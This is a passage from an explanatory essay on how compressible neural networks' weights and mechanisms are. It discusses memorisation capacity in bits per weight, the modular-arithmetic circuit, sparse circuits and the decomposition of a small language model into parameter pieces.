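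Their experiment also shows that a network can compute a simple function without having compressible weights. Each random network had more than 10,000 independently drawn weights, which have no short exact description, yet many of these networks computed simple functions. A preference for simple functions is therefore not enough to show that the weights or the mechanism are simple.

### The weights

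Language models often store each weight in 16 bits, commonly with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the order of magnitude and 7 for the digits. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports that the 8 bits for magnitude carry only 2 to 3 bits of information, because most weights are of similar size. If the other 8 bits are incompressible, storing the weights exactly takes 10 or 11 bits each, about a third less. Shuffling the weights would stop the network from working but leave this saving unchanged, so the saving does not depend on how training arranged them.

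Rounding the weights saves more storage. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that language models could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

We need a theory of how many bits it takes to describe a network's weights. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting both the model and the data encoded with its help. In the classical form of the principle, each weight adds about ½ log₂ n bits to the message for n training examples, or about 10 bits for a million examples. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that this form assumes every setting of the weights gives different predictions, which is false for neural networks. For example, if a signal is multiplied by two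 weights in succession, only their product matters, so weights of 2 and 3 give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 6. The classical formula counts both weights in full, even though the predictions depend on only one number.

Another way to count avoids listing the weights. A sender and a receiver both have the training images and the same training program, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels one at a time, encoding each with a network trained on the labels already sent. Early labels take more bits because the network predicts them badly. Suppose 1,000 labels take 300 bits in total, and the fully trained network would have encoded them in 100. The extra 200 bits, which statisticians call the regret, are needed because the network has to be learned along the way.

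*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the regret gives an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, which researchers had previously argued only informally. The length is relative to the weights that the training program tends to produce from its inputs. With a short description of this kind, someone could recreate the network without learning anything about how it reaches its answers.

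### Stored facts

The amount of data a model has memorised sets a lower limit on the length of any description of its weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens (units of text, usually words or pieces of words) drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then calculated how many bits it took to encode the sequences using the trained model's predictions. The total reduction from 704 bits per sequence is the amount the model had memorised.

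As the number of sequences grew, the amount the models memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights memorised 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits added no capacity.

Random sequences have no short description. If a model that had memorised such sequences could be described in fewer bits than it had memorised, that description would also encode the sequences in fewer bits than they require, which is impossible. A model with 16-bit weights that has memorised 3.6 bits of random data per weight therefore cannot be compressed by more than a factor of about 4.4 without losing some of that data.

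The measured capacity depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from earlier work, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 when small transformers memorised random labels. Training does not always find the best weights, so all of these are minimum estimates of what a network could store.

Ordinary text, unlike random sequences, has patterns. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on text memorised particular passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, the models memorised less of it and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorised more than a tiny part of its training text.

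What such a model learns instead need not be compressible. Morris and colleagues count something as memorised only if a reference model, usually larger or trained on more text, does not predict it equally well. If thousands of documents give the height of a mountain, the reference model probably predicts it too, so the height counts as generalisation. But no rule yields the height, and storing it takes as many bits as it would if it counted as memorised.

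It is more useful to separate the facts a network stores from the machinery that uses them. Suppose a network stores the birth dates of a million people, all born in the same century. Each date takes about 15 bits, so the dates take about 15 million bits in total. The procedure "find the name and return its date" takes a few lines and does not grow with the list. Measurements of capacity set a minimum length for a description of the whole network, but the machinery could still be simple. Protein folding has the same division between the native contact map, which is long, and Q, which only counts the native contacts that have formed.

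This reply to the memorisation results would be stronger if researchers could separate the two parts in a real network, but the design of a transformer does not separate them. According to *Physics of Language Models*, models stored about 2 bits per weight even without the layers that process each token separately, so facts are not confined to one kind of layer. The paper also tested models that divide many of their weights among 32 "experts" and use only a few at a time. They used 8.8% of their weights on any one input, yet ordinary models of the same total size could store only 1.3 times as much. Most stored facts are irrelevant to any particular answer, so a description of how a network reaches one answer might leave out most of its weights.

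### A mechanism that researchers could write down

The best-known short description of a mechanism comes from a network that does clock arithmetic. In 2023 Neel Nanda and co-workers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, with a penalty on large weights. It first memorised those pairs, and only much later began to answer the others correctly.

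They found that the network represented each number as a set of angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, and the network uses its sine and cosine. Multiplying these values gives the cosine of the sum, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The score for each possible answer c is then approximately a weighted sum, over a few frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

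Every term reaches its maximum, 1, when c is the correct remainder. With only one frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the correct one. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at others, so adding several frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer and the rest.

The network used five frequencies. The formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in its scores, and removing the remainder lowered the loss. Naming five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes about 22 bits, plus a few more for their strengths, while the network has roughly 200,000 weights. In this case the mechanism has a short description that loses none of the performance, although the description leaves out which units carry which frequency.

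Knowing the function would not have been enough to find this mechanism. Ziqian Zhong and co-workers reported later in 2023 that a network with a different design could learn a different procedure for the same sums. The example is also a favourable case, because the task can be stated in a sentence and the penalty on weights discouraged memorisation. It shows that training can produce a compressible mechanism, but a language model has no single rule of this kind to find.

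### Disordered internals behind correct answers

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce untidy mechanisms. Under its "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, a network splits what should be one piece of information into disconnected pieces (fracture), and these mix with others, so that behaviours that should be independent affect each other (entanglement). Fracture makes a description of the network longer, because it has to cover the same operation several times in slightly different forms.

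The main experiment compares small networks that each draw one picture by taking the position of a point and returning its colour. The output of every hidden unit can also be viewed as a picture. Some of the networks evolved over many generations as people picked the images they found interesting, while others learned by ordinary training to reproduce the same images. The final pictures were nearly identical, but only the evolved networks were largely orderly inside.

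The result complicates the comparison between training and evolution, because the orderly networks came from selection without a fixed target, while the disorderly ones were trained directly to reproduce the target picture. It also confirms that a network's function does not determine how well organised its mechanism is. But a network that only has to copy one picture gains little from reusing its parts, whereas a language model has to handle a huge range of text with limited weights, which may favour reuse. The idea that large models are equally fractured is a conjecture that results from these small networks cannot settle.

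One response is to add a constraint during training that favours order. In 2025 Leo Gao and co-workers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed everything not needed for a simple task, which often left a small circuit whose units matched recognisable concepts. Sparser weights made the circuits more readable but the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

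The need to force networks to form readable circuits is some evidence against the premise that training yields compressible computation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "readable" here refers to individual units and connections, and a mechanism can have a short description in other terms. For example, the weights of the clock-arithmetic network look irregular until one rewrites them as frequencies.

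How much capability a network loses when its connections are sparse may also depend on whether the number of units is held fixed. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 8 hidden units to detect whether all four inputs were on in any of eight groups. It was right 78.7% of the time. They then split every unit in two and divided its connections between the halves, keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. After further training, accuracy rose to 99.4% if the split kept each group's inputs together and 88.7% if it was random. Fewer features had to share a unit, so they interfered less. The gains shrank when the original network had plenty of units, and Kong and colleagues did not test transformers. Still, a sparsely connected network can perform well if it has enough units.

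### Taking a language model apart

Researchers have also looked for simpler parts in networks trained in the ordinary way. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) searched for directions in weight space such that only a few affect the network's answer to any one input. They tested the method on a network that passes five features through only two hidden units, which forces the features into superposition. It recovered five parts, one per feature, almost exactly, but its reconstruction of the weights' effects had an error of 19% because the features interfere with each other. The researchers expect a smaller error in larger networks, which have more room for nearly independent directions.

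Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went on to decompose a complete, though small, language model. It has four layers and 67 million weights, of which about 28 million are in the 24 matrices that do the processing. They wrote each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ sum of u_c v_cᵀ,

where v_c is the one direction a piece responds to and u_c is the one direction it writes to. A second network learned to predict which pieces the model needs at each token.

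It is easy to do this without learning anything about the model's mechanism. Someone could invent one piece for each training input, a set of weights chosen to give the right output on that input alone. Each answer would then need only one piece, but the collection would be a lookup table. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues required the output to stay the same when they removed any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly. Pieces invented for other inputs would fail this test, because leaving some of them in would change the output. During training, a search procedure looked for the combinations of removals that changed the output most.

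The final decomposition used 9,972 pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. The table gives the loss when different pieces are kept. The last column shows what fraction of its original training the model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
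| Needed pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the 205 or so needed pieces raises the loss by 0.23, so the model typically gives the correct next token about 20% less probability. This cancels the gains from most of the training, because the last improvements in loss take the most compute. Using the formula for clock arithmetic, by contrast, did not reduce performance.

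Naming 205 pieces out of 9,972 in this description takes about 1,400 bits per token, compared with 7 bits for recording Q at one moment. The pieces themselves must also be listed, and each consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. The full list has between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices, so the decomposition may take as much space as the model it describes. The description is much shorter for an individual answer, because the pieces needed contain only 1% to 3% as many numbers as the matrices.

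We would expect that pattern if a model consisted of a great many stored facts and special-purpose routines, few of which matter at any moment. We cannot tell from the pattern what the proportion of facts to routines is.

The pieces seem to correspond to something real in the model. Most respond to recognisable kinds of text, and Bushnaq and colleagues altered the model's predictions of emoticons by changing one direction in a single piece. The results were less reassuring when they tested arbitrary removals by searching for damaging combinations. After 20 steps of the search, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's original and altered predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces severely damages the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete resistance to such searches may be unrealistic, because a search can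 always add up small amounts of interference, but they expect better methods could do much more.

They also acknowledge that their method shortens the wrong description, because it minimises only the number of weights in use. An account of the mechanism also has to include how the pieces combine as signals pass through the nonlinear units, and a few hundred pieces could interact simply or in ways too complicated to understand. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the interactions are simpler than the worst case, but they call this evidence far from definitive. Decomposing larger models would show whether the number of pieces needed per token stays in the hundreds as the total number of pieces grows.
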